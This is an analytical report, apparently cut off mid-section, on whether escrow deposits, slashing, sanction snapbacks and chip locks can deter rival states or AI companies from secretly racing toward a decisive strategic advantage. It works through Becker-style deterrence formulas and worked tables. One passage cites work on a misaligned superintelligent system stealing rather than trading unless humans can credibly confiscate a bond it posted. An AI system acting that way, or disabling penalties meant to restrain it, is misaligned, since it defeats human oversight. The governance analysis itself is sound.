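# Whether Any Escrow Can Outweigh a Winner-Take-All Prize from Advanced AI

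## What are automated penalties, and what would they be asked to prevent?

An automated penalty is a loss imposed under a preset rule when a breach of an agreement is detected, so nobody has to decide at that point whether to punish. Some writers on AI governance are interested in the idea because rival states have no common court or police force to hold them to a promise about AI.

Suppose two such states promise each other not to train any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Each places assets, such as gold, bonds, or perhaps a large stock of AI chips, with a custodian in a third country. If inspectors find that one state has exceeded the limit, the custodian destroys that state's assets or gives them to the other state. Now suppose officials in one capital come to believe that a secret project lasting about a year would make their country dominant over every other,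 including the custodian's. Could any deposit deter them, when they can calculate what they would lose and believe they would gain nearly everything?

In this report's terms, the assets are the *escrow* (also called the stake or collateral), something of value that a party hands over in advance and forfeits if it breaks the agreement. The secret project is a *breach*, which means breaking an agreement in order to get ahead in AI, and the state behind it is the *defector*. The officials hope for a *winner-take-all prize*, a gain that goes almost entirely to whoever comes first.

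### Deposits, slashing, sanctions and chip locks

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sketches an escrow of this sort for the United States. The country would house a significant number of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control, and keep using them remotely to train and run AI systems. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips have an advantage over money because a state that can still use them can leave them abroad indefinitely. A money deposit must eventually be returned, and a patient state could wait until then to break the agreement. Under this proposal, the United States would promise not to use a dominant position to threaten the survival of other states. It would therefore be tempted to break its promise after winning the race, whereas the two rivals in the case above would be tempted before the race was won.

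*Slashing* is the automatic confiscation of a blockchain participant's deposit after provable misconduct. On the Ethereum network, the participants who vouch for new entries in the shared record must each lock up at least 32 units of the network's currency. If one of them signs two conflicting versions of the record, the software destroys part of the deposit and expels the signer. No hearing is needed because the two signatures prove the misconduct. The main reason to be careful in applying this analogy to AI is that a training run in a hidden data centre leaves no comparable evidence.

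Sanctions can also take effect automatically, or nearly so. The United Nations Security Council included such a mechanism, called a "snapback", in Resolution 2231 of 2015, which accompanied the nuclear deal with Iran. If any party to the deal notified the Council of significant non-performance, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could not shield Iran with a veto, since stopping the sanctions required a new resolution. Patell and Guest cite the snapback as a structural precedent but describe it as only "somewhat automatic", because a party has to file the notice and the Council can still halt the penalty.

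Finally, a *chip lock* is a mechanism in or around AI chips that stops or limits their use when agreed conditions are not met. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put devices on the hardware that could, among other things, keep AI systems from acquiring particular threatening capabilities. Its proponents think the technology might still take several years to develop.

Patell and Guest call the use of recoverable deposits to demonstrate restraint "relatively unprecedented", and they think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to such a scheme today. Their precedent for a self-executing penalty comes from nuclear diplomacy, and they cite no AI agreement between rivals that is backed by collateral.

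### Promises without a court

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how enemies can make agreements that hold. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A firm that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract. The right to be sued is the power to make a promise, and parties need that power whenever an agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat. Enforcing the promise takes an authority that can punish and some way of telling whether punishment is due. Rival states have no such authority above them, and they often can't tell whether punishment is due.

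Ancient rulers in the same position exchanged hostages. A king who sent his daughter to live at his enemy's court gave the enemy a reason to believe him. Schelling half seriously proposed a modern version in which every American five-year-old would attend kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the old one left. He saw no chance that the United States would start a nuclear war under those conditions. He also argued that a stable nuclear balance is the same bargain without moving anyone, because each side's whole population is already at the other's mercy. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later note on the book, Schelling counted such customs among the forerunners of confidence-building measures and the hotline.

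Schelling saw a flaw in using hostages that also applies to escrow. A king who hands over a girl as a hostage may be unable to convince his enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. How well a stake deters depends on how much its owner values it when tempted to break the agreement, and the other side can only guess at that.

Schelling's discussion of threats gives a reason to make the penalty automatic. Once the forbidden act has happened, punishing it usually hurts the punisher too and no longer prevents anything, so both sides would rather find an excuse to let it pass. A threat is therefore more believable the less room it leaves for judgment. Handing the penalty to a third party helps, but only to a degree. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets an outsider $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can offer the outsider a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.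 A defector could bargain with a custodian in much the same way, or frighten him. A rule that runs without the custodian's consent gives the defector less opportunity to do either.

An automated penalty can only be tied to something visible. Schelling's example is a penalty on carrying weapons rather than on using them. An AI agreement would likewise have to restrict something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used in a training run, even though the parties' real fear is domination.

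An agreement can also hold without a court if keeping it is worth more to each party than breaking it. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) describes parties who each decide alone whether to continue. A party stops if and only if it would gain more by stopping now than the expected present value of continuing, which is what all the future benefits are worth to it today. No outsider enforces the agreement, rules on violations or sets damages. The injured party's only recourse is to end the arrangement (Telser, 1987, *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*). A shop and its supplier can deal honestly for decades on this basis.

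An escrow agreement isn't self-enforcing by Telser's strict standard, because it needs a custodian and some way to establish a violation. From here on, this report uses a broader sense, in which a *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party keeps because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, with no higher authority to compel it. An escrow agreement can meet this definition because the custodian can't compel a state to do anything and can only withhold what it already holds. The deposit matters most against a party that expects never to need its partners again, because that is where Telser's own sanction is weakest.

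### The prize

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace people at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines *superintelligence* as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Either could bring great wealth to whoever built it first, but wealth alone would leave the rest of the world able to respond. The harder problem for an escrow is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*. A participant in KatjaGrace's online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book gave his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (*Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace, 2014).

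Later writers have described this in more detail. Patell and Guest add that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the same condition as one superpower becoming able to neutralise any adversary quickly and with little or no loss to itself. This condition is very hard to meet between nuclear powers because, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out, superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it undermined a rival's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn that deterrence.

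It is also unclear what the advantage would consist of. Many people assume that the first to cross some threshold wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that dominance may depend instead on being far enough ahead of the competition, so a state could get there first and gain little. Historical examples don't settle the matter. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors among the Aztecs, but when a member of the reading group cited the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive advantage, others replied that imported disease and local rebels accounted for much of the Spanish success.

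For deterrence, though, the facts about a decisive advantage matter less than what the officials deciding whether to breach believe. They will be tempted if they think such an advantage is possible, even if they are wrong, and they won't be tempted by a real one they have never considered.

### Two games

Game theorists use tables like the one below to show why agreements fail. This one is a *prisoner's dilemma*, with numbers from a matrix in Schelling. States A and B each decide whether to keep or breach the agreement, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

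| | B keeps | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A breaches** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 2 by breaching and 1 by keeping it. If B breaches, A gets 0 by breaching and −1 by keeping it. So A does better by breaching, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both breach and end with 0, though each would have had 1 if both had kept the agreement.

A deposit can fix this. If every breach is certain to forfeit 1.5, A gets 0.5 for breaching against a partner who keeps the agreement and −1.5 for breaching against one who doesn't, so keeping is better in both cases. But this works only because the temptation is small. If the payoff for breaching against a partner who keeps the agreement were 100 instead of 2, a forfeit of 1.5 would no longer prevent that breach. Any escrow is a finite penalty, which Schelling says binds only if it exceeds the gain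 from breaking an agreement, in contrast to a "wholly potent" penalty, which is so large that a party would keep its word in all circumstances.

If the lone breacher gets 0 instead of 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the result is a *coordination game*. The payoff might be lower because a hurried secret project is likely to end in an accident.

| | B keeps | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
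| **A breaches** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to keep the agreement if B keeps it, and to breach if B breaches. The agreement can hold by itself, since neither side gains by breaching alone. Schelling's example is a treasure map torn in half. Fear that the other side will breach can still wreck the agreement, but inspection may calm that fear more cheaply than a deposit would.

However, the two states may expect different payoffs. One government may think that racing ahead alone would end in disaster while the other thinks it would end in victory, and neither can see the payoffs the other expects.

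### Punishment and denial

A forfeited deposit and a locked chip affect different parts of the defector's decision. In a lecture on deterrence from *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) lists reducing one's own freedom of action and manipulating one's future payoffs as separate ways to make a commitment credible. An escrow manipulates payoffs through *punishment*, because a breach is still possible but the defector forfeits the deposit afterwards. A chip lock that halts a forbidden training run reduces freedom of action, which is a form of *denial* because it makes the breach unlikely to succeed. Schelling gives an example of denial in which two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness.

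The size of the prize affects deposits and locks differently. If the prize is large enough, a deposit fails even when the custodian is honest and collects the full amount, because the defector still comes out ahead. A lock that holds will stop a state no matter how much it wants the prize. A larger prize justifies more effort to break the lock or build chips without it, but the defector then needs engineering success as well as a willingness to pay.

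The same hardware can serve both purposes. Under what Patell and Guest call automatic degradation, credible evidence of a first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of key assets belonging to the state that struck, such as the power supply of its military data centres, so a lock can also carry out a punishment. The drawback of such a severe penalty is that a state facing it will want to be very sure that an adversary can't fake the trigger.

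### What hangs on the answer

If rivals can't make believable promises about AI, they may turn to worse remedies. Schelling remarked that a nation known to be close to an "absolutely potent" surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it unilaterally, if it can find a way, because its enemy might otherwise strike in desperation while there is still time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar reasoning about AI to tempt states into sabotage or attacks on data centres. Fear of preventive war led Patell and Guest to consider escrow.

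The answer also affects how much central authority the world would need. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. If automated penalties can bind even the strongest states and companies, rivals could restrain one another without creating such an agency. If they can't, there is a stronger argument that only a global authority could make the leader in AI keep its word. In that case, the world might not be able to avoid a singleton for long, since a defector who won a decisive and lasting advantage would become one, and the rest of the world would have had no say in its terms.

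## How large must a stake be to deter a breach?

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a forfeit of 1.5 deterred both states because any state that breached was certain to lose it. A real defector may hope to keep its stake, either because inspectors miss the breach or because the breach succeeds so completely that nobody can make the winner pay. A larger stake can make up for weak inspection, but it does far less to deter a defector who expects to win, as the short calculation below shows.

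### Becker's condition

The modern economics of penalties begins with *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

Suppose an offence brings a gain g, the chance of conviction is r, and the punishment is as bad for the offender as losing a sum f. (Becker's letter for the chance of conviction is p, which has another meaning below.) The offender's expected utility is

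r × U(g − f) + (1 − r) × U(g)

where U is the utility he gets from a sum of money. If he cares only about the average sum, which economists call being risk neutral, this comes to g − rf. The offence stops paying once rf exceeds g, that is, once the punishment times the chance of suffering it exceeds the gain. A theft worth $1,000 with one chance in five of conviction calls for a fine above $5,000.

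Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, trace dividing by the probability of being caught to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Their formula divides the harm done, rather than the offender's gain, because they want to permit an offence that benefits the offender more than it hurts everyone else. The parties to an AI agreement want to stop every breach, including one worth a great deal to the defector, so the relevant figure is the gain. Becker wrote that if deterrence were the only aim, a government could bring the chance of conviction close to 1 and make the punishment exceed the gain, but he objected that catching and punishing people is expensive.

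Deterrence depends on the punishment multiplied by its probability, so a government can halve the chance of conviction and keep the same deterrence by doubling the fine. Becker saw that with risk-neutral offenders, the least expensive policy would make conviction very rare and punishment very severe. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, quote the economist Kolm's summary of the extreme case, "hang offenders with probability zero". They also list reasons why real penalties are less extreme, including that bankrupt offenders can't pay unlimited fines. Polinsky and Shavell advise using fines up to the offender's full wealth before considering prison. Nobody can imprison a state, so the penalty for a state can't exceed its wealth.

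The required deposit also depends on whether a caught offender keeps the gain. In Becker's formula, the offender keeps it and pays the fine out of it. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for deposits that parties in a supply chain would forfeit for false reports, considers both possibilities. If the liar keeps the gain, the deposit must exceed g/r. If detection cancels the gain, the deposit must exceed only g(1 − r)/r. With even odds of detection, the deposit must therefore exceed twice the gain in the first case and the gain itself in the second. A breach that ended in a decisive strategic advantage would be worse for the custodian than either case, since the winner would keep the gain and might never lose the deposit.

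### When only a failed defector pays

In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, Apolte (2015) models a government that can punish disloyal people only if it survives. A plotter who joins for a share of the spoils compares the reward, weighted by the chance that the government falls, with the punishment, weighted by the chance that it survives. As the government's chance of survival approaches zero, the punishment needed to keep this plotter loyal grows without limit.

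*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats a nuclear first strike in the same way. The attacker gains V if the strike disarms the enemy, suffers destruction D if it doesn't, and loses a further amount I either way. If the chance of disarming the enemy is π, the attack breaks even when V equals [I + (1 − π)D]/π. If D is 10 and I is ignored, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worth making only for a prize above 90, while one with a 90% chance needs a prize of just over 1. Nuclear deterrence works in this model because retaliation is terrible and likely. The paper finds no equivalent of retaliation in a race to AGI, since it assumes that the leader would dominate the other side in every domain.

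The same reasoning carries over to an escrow. The model that follows is an illustration made for this report, not a published result. A state or company decides once whether to breach. If it complies, the outcome is worth C to it. A breach wins with chance p, and the winner then enjoys W and forfeits nothing. With chance 1 − p the breach fails and leaves the defector with something worth F, from which the custodian takes the stake L with chance q. On average a breach is therefore worth

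pW + (1 − p)(F − qL)

and the stake deters if this is no more than C. Putting L alone on one side gives the size of stake required:

L ≥ [pW + (1 − p)F − C] / [(1 − p)q]

The numerator is the average gain from a breach with no stake in place. The denominator is the chance that the custodian ever collects, since the breach has to fail and the penalty then has to go through. So this is still Becker's rule, a temptation divided by the chance of paying for it. (If the numerator is negative, the party already prefers to comply and no stake is necessary.)

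Unlike in ordinary crime, the chance of paying can't rise above 1 − p. Perfect inspectors and an incorruptible custodian can only raise q to 1, unless they also make the breach less likely to succeed, which lowers p. The formula includes p twice because a better chance of winning makes the breach more tempting and the penalty less likely.

An example shows how fast the required stake grows. Let q be 1, C be 1 and F be 0.8, so that a failed breach is worth a fifth less than complying, even before any penalty. The value of winning is either 2 or 10. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses the same scale, with cooperation at 1 and victory at, for example, 2. The last column shows what would change if the custodian could also collect from a winner.

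| Chance that the breach wins (p) | Stake needed if W = 2 | Stake needed if W = 10 | Stake needed if W = 2 and winners pay too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 5.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 8.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.30 | 13.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 8.80 | 80.80 | 0.88 |

In the entry for W = 2 and p = 0.6, the breach is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.52 before any penalty, which is 0.52 more than complying. The custodian collects only in the 40% of cases where the breach fails, so the stake has to be 0.52/0.4 = 1.30. If the custodian also collected from winners, a stake of 0.52 would be enough.

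A finite prize can defeat an escrow. With W still at 2, the stake needed to deter a breach is 8.8 when the breach has a 90% chance of winning and 98.8 when it has a 99% chance. If the breach is certain to win, the custodian never collects the stake, so its size doesn't matter. If winners also had to pay, the required stake would level off at 1, the difference between W and C.

### The ceiling on deterrence

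Most of the stakes in the table are impossible because they exceed what the party would have left to forfeit. On a scale where zero means losing everything, a party that defects and fails still has F, so its stake can't exceed F, which is 0.8 in this example.

Now suppose the party pledges all of it and the custodian always collects after a failure, so that L = F and q = 1. A failed breach is then worth nothing, a breach is worth pW on average, and the stake deters only if

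p ≤ C/W

No escrow can deter a breach if the chance of winning is higher than 1/W, where W is the value officials place on winning divided by the value they place on complying. This limit is one half when W = 2 and one tenth when W = 10. The same condition gives the largest prize that an escrow can outweigh. If officials put the chance of success at 90%, even a total stake deters them only if they value winning at no more than about 1.11 times what they get by complying.

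The ratio C/W is the chance of victory at which officials would find a lottery between victory and total ruin as attractive as complying. An official who would be indifferent at even odds has W = 2, and one who would be indifferent at a one-in-ten chance of victory has W = 10. W therefore measures appetite for a gamble, so a value of 10 doesn't mean ten times the money or territory.

Coups give some sense of the odds at which people take such gambles. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least a week. If those plotters had faced even odds and been certain to lose everything if they failed, the model would imply that they valued power at least twice as highly as staying loyal. This inference is loose because the average success rate isn't the chance that any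 particular group of plotters saw in advance, and because the count leaves out plots that never came into the open, so it can't show how many people the odds deterred.

With no stake, a party complies as long as p is no greater than (C − F)/(W − F). When W is 2, that limit is 0.17, and the largest possible stake raises it to 0.50. When W is 10, the largest possible stake raises the limit only from 0.02 to 0.10, so a one-in-nine chance of winning is still enough to tempt a party that has pledged everything it would have left.

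A stake of more realistic size does less. For any stake L the limit is

p ≤ (C − F + qL)/(W − F + qL)

and a stake worth a tenth of C, collected without fail, raises the limit from 0.17 to 0.23 when W is 2. When W is 10, the limit rises from about 0.02 to about 0.03.

The ceiling C/W doesn't depend on F, but F determines how much a stake can add to deterrence. Suppose a failed bid would already leave the defector with nothing, perhaps because its rivals would respond with a devastating war. Then F is zero, the limit is C/W even without an escrow, and an escrow adds nothing. An escrow is most useful when a government could otherwise try, fail and return to roughly the position it had before. At best, the stake makes failure as bad for that government as total defeat would have been.

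A party that suspects its rival of cheating expects less from its own compliance, which lowers C. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined a related threshold for nuclear war, the "critical risk". For Soviet leaders, it was the chance of an American attack at which striking first and waiting would look equally good. It equals the gap in value between peace and striking first, divided by the gap between peace and being struck first. Vulnerable American missiles lowered the critical risk by making a Soviet first strike more rewarding, and when it was low, even an ambiguous warning could make attack look sensible. Suspicion can weaken an AI agreement in a similar way. If it cuts C from 1 to 0.7 while W stays at 2, the ceiling drops from 0.50 to 0.35, and a custodian cannot raise it again by holding more collateral.

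A party can be deterred even from a breach that would probably have worked. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models secret advances in AI, gives the example of a country that must go undetected for 12 months to complete its advance. If monitoring has a 32% chance of catching the country in time, cheating and cooperating are equally attractive, although cheating would still succeed about 68% of the time. Prevention is therefore a different standard from deterrence, and by the paper's formula, holding the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as many inspection findings per month as deterrence does. A limit as high as 68% is possible only when the prize is modest. If a caught country lost everything, that limit would imply that winning was worth about one and a half times as much as cooperating.

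### Too small or uncollectable

A stake can fail to deter a breach because it is too small, so that a defector who lost all of it would still come out ahead. Even a large enough stake can fail if the custodian can't collect it from the winner. These two failures are easy to confuse because the breach goes ahead in both cases.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States place assets in escrow, but a deposit large enough to matter may be politically impossible, and a feasible one may be small compared with the economic and military benefits of powerful AI. A country with powerful AI might also steal the deposit back.

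One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen in the model if winners paid too. The next table gives the highest chance of winning at which a party still complies, with C at 1 and F at 0.8 as before.

| Arrangement | W = 2 | W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Largest stake, taken after half of failed breaches (q = 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.06 |
| Largest stake, taken after every failed breach | 0.50 | 0.10 |
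| Largest stake, taken from winners as well | 0.83 | 0.11 |

With the smaller prize, the main problem is collecting the stake. Ensuring that failed defectors always pay raises the limit from 0.375 to 0.50, and collecting from winners as well raises it to 0.83. With the larger prize, the stake is too small for better enforcement to help much. Even a custodian who could always collect, including from a winner who ruled the world, would raise the limit only from 0.10 to 0.11. Investing in a custodian beyond the winner's reach is therefore worthwhile when the prize is a few times the value of complying, but nearly pointless when it is ten times that value.

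In *STAKESURE*, Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) call a blockchain network safe when the least an attacker must lose, the "cost-of-corruption", exceeds the most he could extract, the "profit-from-corruption". In June 2023 Ethereum carried about $410 billion of assets, secured by about $33 billion of deposits. In their model an attack needs the cooperation of a third of the depositors, which puts about $11 billion at risk of slashing. That could still be enough, because an attacker can't take the full $410 billion. He profits only from transactions that prompt someone to act outside the network, as when an exchange pays out before the fraud is discovered. The stake has to exceed what a breach can take, which may be far less than the value of everything the agreement protects.

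Deb and colleagues also explain why the loss must fall specifically on the cheat. If an attack only destroyed the currency's value, honest holders would lose as much as the attackers. A briber could then recruit each participant for almost nothing, because each would lose his holdings whether or not he joined. So L in the model should include only losses that the party could have avoided by complying.

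Collection fails for a different reason, a lack of power over the defector. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines this problem with a misaligned superintelligent system, rather than a state, as the possible thief. It argues that such a system would trade for what it wanted instead of stealing it, as long as humans could credibly impose sanctions such as confiscating a bond it had posted for good behaviour. They couldn't if punishing a theft would cause them greater losses than the theft itself. An automated penalty avoids that problem, but a strong enough defector could disable it.

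Patell and Guest suggest that a custodian might destroy the deposit at the first sign of a breach. Since nobody would yet know how the breach will end, those who go on to win would lose the stake as well as those who fail. Criminal law similarly punishes attempts, which Polinsky and Shavell describe as an implicit way of making sanctions more likely. For W = 2 and p = 0.6, destroying the deposit early reduces the required stake from an impossible 1.30 to a feasible 0.52, provided that detection always comes before victory.

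A defector who has already forfeited everything has no reason to stop. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this problem as marginal deterrence, using the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill his victim. If the penalty for kidnapping is already the maximum, killing adds nothing to it. A state that loses its whole stake on the first day of a forbidden training run is in a similar position, because stopping would not recover the stake and would give up the chance at W. Taking the stake in instalments as the run continues would preserve a reason to stop, but the first instalment would be a weaker deterrent to starting.

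### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that a state acts as a single decision-maker, knows the odds, and picks the option with the higher average value, and any of these assumptions could be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* relies on a simpler version of them when it argues that agreements would favour cautious developers if violating them led to greater losses than complying.

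Officials, like the ordinary offenders in Polinsky and Shavell's survey, act on the odds they perceive, so a stake set at exactly the required level leaves no room for error about their beliefs. With W = 2, a custodian who thinks the other side puts its chances at 0.4 will ask for a stake of 0.47. If the other side's officials actually believe 0.5, the required stake is 0.80, about 70% larger. The custodian also has to estimate W, which a government has good reason to understate.

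Ellsberg gave this kind of error as one reason an apparently sound deterrent can fail. He added that payoffs may shift after the estimate, and that the other side may act on impulse, coordinate badly or have subordinates who act without permission. For all these reasons, the value of complying should exceed the value of a breach by a wide margin. With a total stake and p near C/W, there is no margin. Ellsberg still thought the arithmetic was worth doing, as "a machine for asking useful questions".

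The stake needed also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker noted a widespread view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, and showed that in his theory this implies that offenders enjoy risk. If the officials who would order a breach enjoy risk, raising the chance of collection will deter them more than an equal percentage increase in the stake. Dhami and al-Nowaihi argue that decades of evidence contradict expected-utility theory itself. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. A deposit might therefore deter more than the formula suggests, because forfeiting it means losing something already owned. But people also tend to take bigger risks when every option looks like a loss, so a government convinced that it is falling behind might breach at odds below the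 calculated limit. This evidence concerns individuals, and it is unclear how much applies to cabinets and boards.

The state's treasury loses the deposit, but the people who order the breach may lose nothing personally if it fails and gain enormously if it succeeds. For them, F could be close to C even though the state has forfeited a fortune. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar problem in firms. A firm that expects to pay for the harm its employees cause has a reason to control them, but it can impose only financial penalties by contract, and an employee with few assets may have little to fear from those. They suggest that imprisoning the employee may then be worthwhile. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be to penalize the decision-makers personally as well as taking the state's assets.

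Finally, the formula assumes that a party which complies never loses its stake. Suppose that false alarms cost compliant parties their stakes with chance e. Compliance is then worth only C − eL, and the required stake becomes

L ≥ [pW + (1 − p)F − C] / [(1 − p)q − e]

With W = 2, p = 0.5 and q = 1, a 10% chance of a false alarm (e = 0.1) raises the required stake from 0.80, which is just possible, to 1.00, which isn't. If e reaches (1 − p)q, complying puts the stake at as much risk as cheating does, so increasing the stake won't deter a state that would cheat without one. False alarms also make states less willing to join. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a similar constraint for monitoring, under which each country signs only if cooperation, net of inspection costs, is better than racing without an agreement. The collateral a government expects to lose to false alarms also counts as a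 cost of joining, and it grows with the stake.

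## How much could a company or a state put at stake?

A party can't forfeit more than it has. In the model above, that limit was F, the value left to a defector whose breach fails. F was set at 0.8, but a real stake consists of money, chips or an executive's freedom, and someone must be able to take it.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person "judgment-proof" if he can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens deterrence. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and raising the penalty above $100 million won't deter it.

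In Shavell's model of accident precautions, people under strict liability pay for any accident they cause, however careful they were, and those with very few assets take no care. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took too little care. This gives them a stronger incentive to take care, because enough care removes the liability entirely. Suppose a $4,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 2%. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth taking only for people with more than $50,000 to lose, since it saves them 8% of their assets on average. Under negligence, it saves them 10%, so it is worth taking for anyone with more than $40,000. An escrow gives the same stronger incentive, because a party that complies keeps its deposit, barring false alarms.

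One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets before anyone may start a risky activity, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can shut out poorer parties who ought to take part. His earlier article describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude poorer firms willing to pay that $100,000. A large compulsory deposit for AI developers would likewise favour the richest companies, which may also be closest to the prize.

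Compulsory insurance adds the insurer's money to the injurer's. But in Shavell's model, fully insured customers take no care if the insurer can't observe how careful they are. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear of this effect. Insurance would be even worse for an escrow, because a defector would have nothing at stake if an insurer or ally had promised to replace the deposit. The agreement would have to forbid such promises.

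Liability can also extend to parties with assets and some control over the injurer, such as a parent company or, for an AI developer, perhaps its largest investors. Shavell suggests criminal punishment as a last resort, because it can deter people who have no money left to lose.

### Bonds and hostages

Another approach is to give a party something to lose. Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) considers how a government could keep its officials from taking bribes. The government can pay them more than they would earn elsewhere, so that they lose income if dismissed, and recover the cost by charging an entrance fee for the job, which acts as a bond. In the version presented in Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, an official who is caught earns only his outside wage. If the bribe is b and the chance of detection is r, the extra pay must exceed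 b(1 − r)/r to deter bribery. If the chance of detection is one in five, the extra pay must exceed four times the bribe.

The same rule applies to anyone who guards an AI agreement. A state that expected to dominate the world could offer an inspector $1 billion to overlook a data centre. At the same odds of detection, a purely selfish inspector would stay honest only if his job were worth at least $4 billion more to him than his next best option. Real inspectors have other motives, but when the prize is larger, the inspectors and the custodian must have more at stake, as must the parties.

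The custodian may also want the deposit for itself. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how firms use hostages to support trade, for instance when a supplier must build special equipment for a buyer who might cancel. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, asks why the buyer doesn't simply post cash equal to the supplier's investment, which would be ideal in a simple model. But a supplier holding the cash might provoke a breach, or find a legal technicality, and keep it. It might also exaggerate its investment to demand a larger bond. Even an honest supplier could haggle over events the contract didn't cover.

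Williamson imagines a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage. The king should offer the "ugly" one because she is less tempting to her captor. This addresses the risk that the captor might value the hostage too much, which differs from Schelling's worry that the giver might value her too little.

Gold and bonds are poor hostages by this standard because anyone can spend them. AI chips may be worse, because a host that seized them would gain computing power for its own AI projects. Destroying a forfeited deposit is safer than giving it to the other party, who could then profit from faking a breach. Even if the deposit would be destroyed, a rival might fake a breach to weaken the owner.

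In the earlier formula, a contrived breach counts as a false alarm and raises e, the chance that a compliant party loses its stake. If a larger deposit is more tempting to seize, e will grow with L, so beyond some point adding collateral could weaken deterrence. Williamson mentions arbitration by knowledgeable third parties and a mutual exchange of hostages as ways to reduce this danger.

### What AI companies could deposit

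Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently disclosed its finances to investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its net loss was about $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge on convertible notes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the company had also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, and expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing outside that total.

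Anthropic has promised $895.4 billion to suppliers and landlords, so none of that money could serve as escrow. The sum equals roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. A deposit of one quarter's revenue would be less than 2% of those commitments, and a company making an operating loss would probably have to raise it from investors.

The largest technology firms could deposit more. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or up to $740 billion in total. But the firms have already assigned this money to other uses. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the building boom had pushed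 Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

A company could pledge its own shares instead of cash. The shares would rise in value if a breach succeeded, so the stake would grow with the prize. But the custodian would then need a court that could still make the winner hand over control.

### What states could deposit

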